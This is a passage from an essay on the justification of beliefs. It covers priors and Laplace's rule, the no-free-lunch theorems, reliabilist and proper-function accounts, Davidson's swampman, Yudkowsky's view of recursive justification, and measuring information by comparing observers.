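All three answers follow from Bayes's rule. Someone who uses the barrel prior where Laplace's is correct is like the inverted observer of shoelaces. After two 1s, their expected log loss is 1.60 bits, compared with 0.81 for someone with the right prior and 1 for someone who ignores the first two digits.

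The first prior and Laplace's both seem to assume nothing, so that is no reason to choose the first. Each gives equal probability to a different set of possibilities, which for Laplace's prior are getting no 1s, one, two or three. Philosophers have long known that the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities equally when we have no reason to favour any of them, gives conflicting answers when we divide up the possibilities differently. Beddor thinks a more serious fault is that we will never learn anything from experience if we begin by giving equal credence to every way the world could be, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future.

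A similar result holds for learning methods. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that when performance is averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, every method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen. Among the eight possible sequences of three binary digits, for example, each opening pair is followed once by a 0 and once by a 1. Any rule for guessing the third digit from the first two, such as "expect more of the same" or "expect a change", is therefore right for exactly four sequences.

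The theorems show that no method is good in every possible world, so a correct processor has to suit its surroundings. They don't show that all methods are equally good in our world, because giving every sequence equal weight is itself a strong assumption. With 100 binary digits, equal weighting makes the chance of all 1s less than one in 10³⁰, whereas Laplace's prior makes it one in 101. Even after 99 straight 1s, equal weighting still gives even odds on the next digit.

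Beddor draws the reliabilist conclusion that a prior is justified if it is accurate enough on average across situations relevantly similar to the believer's own. The best prior gives equal weight to each of those situations and none to any others. Under certain conditions, updating it by Bayes's rule is the most reliable way to learn. Ira's prior is therefore unjustified in a world where most emeralds are green, whatever he expects of it. This provides objective probabilities without a circular definition, but we still have to decide which situations are relevantly similar. Beddor also leaves open what to say about Ira if a benevolent demon always fulfils his expectations.

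### What a processor is for

We might try to settle which situations count by asking what the processor is for. A broken fuel gauge is still supposed to show how much fuel there is, because someone designed it to. Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that natural selection gives parts of living things purposes in a similar way. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that cannot do it is defective. In 1993 Alvin Plantinga proposed that a true belief, held firmly enough, is knowledge when it comes from faculties that work properly, in the surroundings they were made for, and according to a good design aimed at truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Graham draws on accounts of function such as Millikan's and judges a process's reliability in the conditions normal for it.

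These theories replace someone's opinion about the probabilities with facts about history. They also distinguish a processor that is working badly from one that is working well in the wrong place. A person surrounded by barn façades, for example, has nothing wrong with their eyes. But selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, so Plantinga has to add that the design must aim at truth and be good at reaching it. Being good at reaching truth is a reliability requirement, so proper function supplements the count of true beliefs and doesn't replace it.

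Relying on history leads to a strange result. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys his body, and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. This *swampman* walks home and seems to recognise his friends. He has no ancestors and no designer, so on a strictly historical view his eyes have no function and cannot be working properly. Yet if we asked him about shoelaces, his answers would carry as many bits of information as Davidson's would have.

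A defender of functions can accept this and say that our intuitions about such freakish cases are worthless. Another reply is that the swampman's eyes acquire a function once they begin to help keep him alive, but it seems odd that he could see perfectly well for some time before he could know anything by sight. Mutual information avoids this problem because it depends on how his states vary with the world, not on where he came from. But it can't explain how a state that nearly always occurs when laces are tied could be a false belief that they are untied, which is the problem functions were meant to solve.

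### Reflecting with the mind one has

Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* accepts that Bayes's rule cannot solve the problem of induction. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white balls from an urn. With Laplace's prior, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, it is 7/11. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who always reason in the second way, so that the more often something happens, the less they expect it to happen again. When asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has "never worked for us before".

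No argument would move them, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer one. He says you can't explain any argument to a rock. He asks whether he should trust his brain the same way he would ask about anything else, by looking at how well it has worked and how natural selection might have produced a brain that can find things out. He uses that same brain to do so because he has no other. He distinguishes this from declaring some assumption beyond question, since he is willing to revise any principle that fails the examination.

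The obvious objection is that this permits circular reasoning. Yudkowsky answers by imagining a sheet of paper on which it is written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way to learn about helium, people could discover facts about the world without observing it. We reject the sheet because we can see no way for the mass of helium to have influenced what was written on it. When we look at how brains developed, we do find that the world influenced them.

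This distinguishes the sheet of paper from the brain, but only for people who already reason as we do. The creatures who expect reversals can also reflect on their method, and they will approve of it. Yudkowsky admits that he has no rule for telling acceptable circular reasoning from the vicious kind, and relies on common sense.

There is, however, one difference between the two methods that doesn't depend on which of them we use. Ordinary induction supports its own continued use if expecting more of the same has usually worked, and supports giving it up if that has usually failed. The reversers' method supports its own continued use when it has failed and supports giving it up when it has worked. Ordinary induction can therefore fail its own test, unlike Roxanne's procedure, and it fails when it has a bad record. This still doesn't prove that a good record will continue, which is what the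 reversers deny.

Plantinga argues against the appeal to natural selection on the grounds that, if evolution is unguided, it selects for useful behaviour whatever beliefs go with it, so we have no reason to expect those beliefs to be mostly true. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution. The usual reply is that creatures with false beliefs about predators and cliffs tend not to behave usefully for long. This is plausible, though less so for beliefs about metaphysics. But we know about predators, cliffs and their effects on animals only through the faculties in question, so the reply is convincing only to someone who already trusts those faculties to some degree.

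### Comparing representations with representations

A more general objection is that nobody ever compares a belief with the world. We compare it with another belief, a photograph or an instrument reading, all of which are representations too. If so, we can perhaps measure the mutual information between two representations, but never between a representation and its target.

Comparing representations can still reveal how much information they carry. Suppose that three observers report on shoelaces that are untied half the time. They make mistakes independently, and each is as accurate about tied laces as about untied ones. We never see the laces, but we find that each pair of observers agrees 82% of the time. If each observer is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This is 0.82 when a is 0.9, and also when a is 0.1. In both cases each observer carries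 0.531 bits about the laces, so we can work out that amount from their agreement alone, but we can't tell whether all three are usually right or usually wrong.

The calculation also assumes that only the laces make their reports agree. If all three were copying a fourth person, or if a demon were showing them the same illusion, they would agree just as well, and the 0.531 bits would be information about something else. We could add a fourth observer or a camera to check, but we would have to make the same assumption about the new source.

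The objection is therefore right that we cannot check all our representations at once from outside, but they may still carry information about the world. Roxanne's gauge carried information about her tank on all ten days, although she could not have learned this from anything she did in that time.
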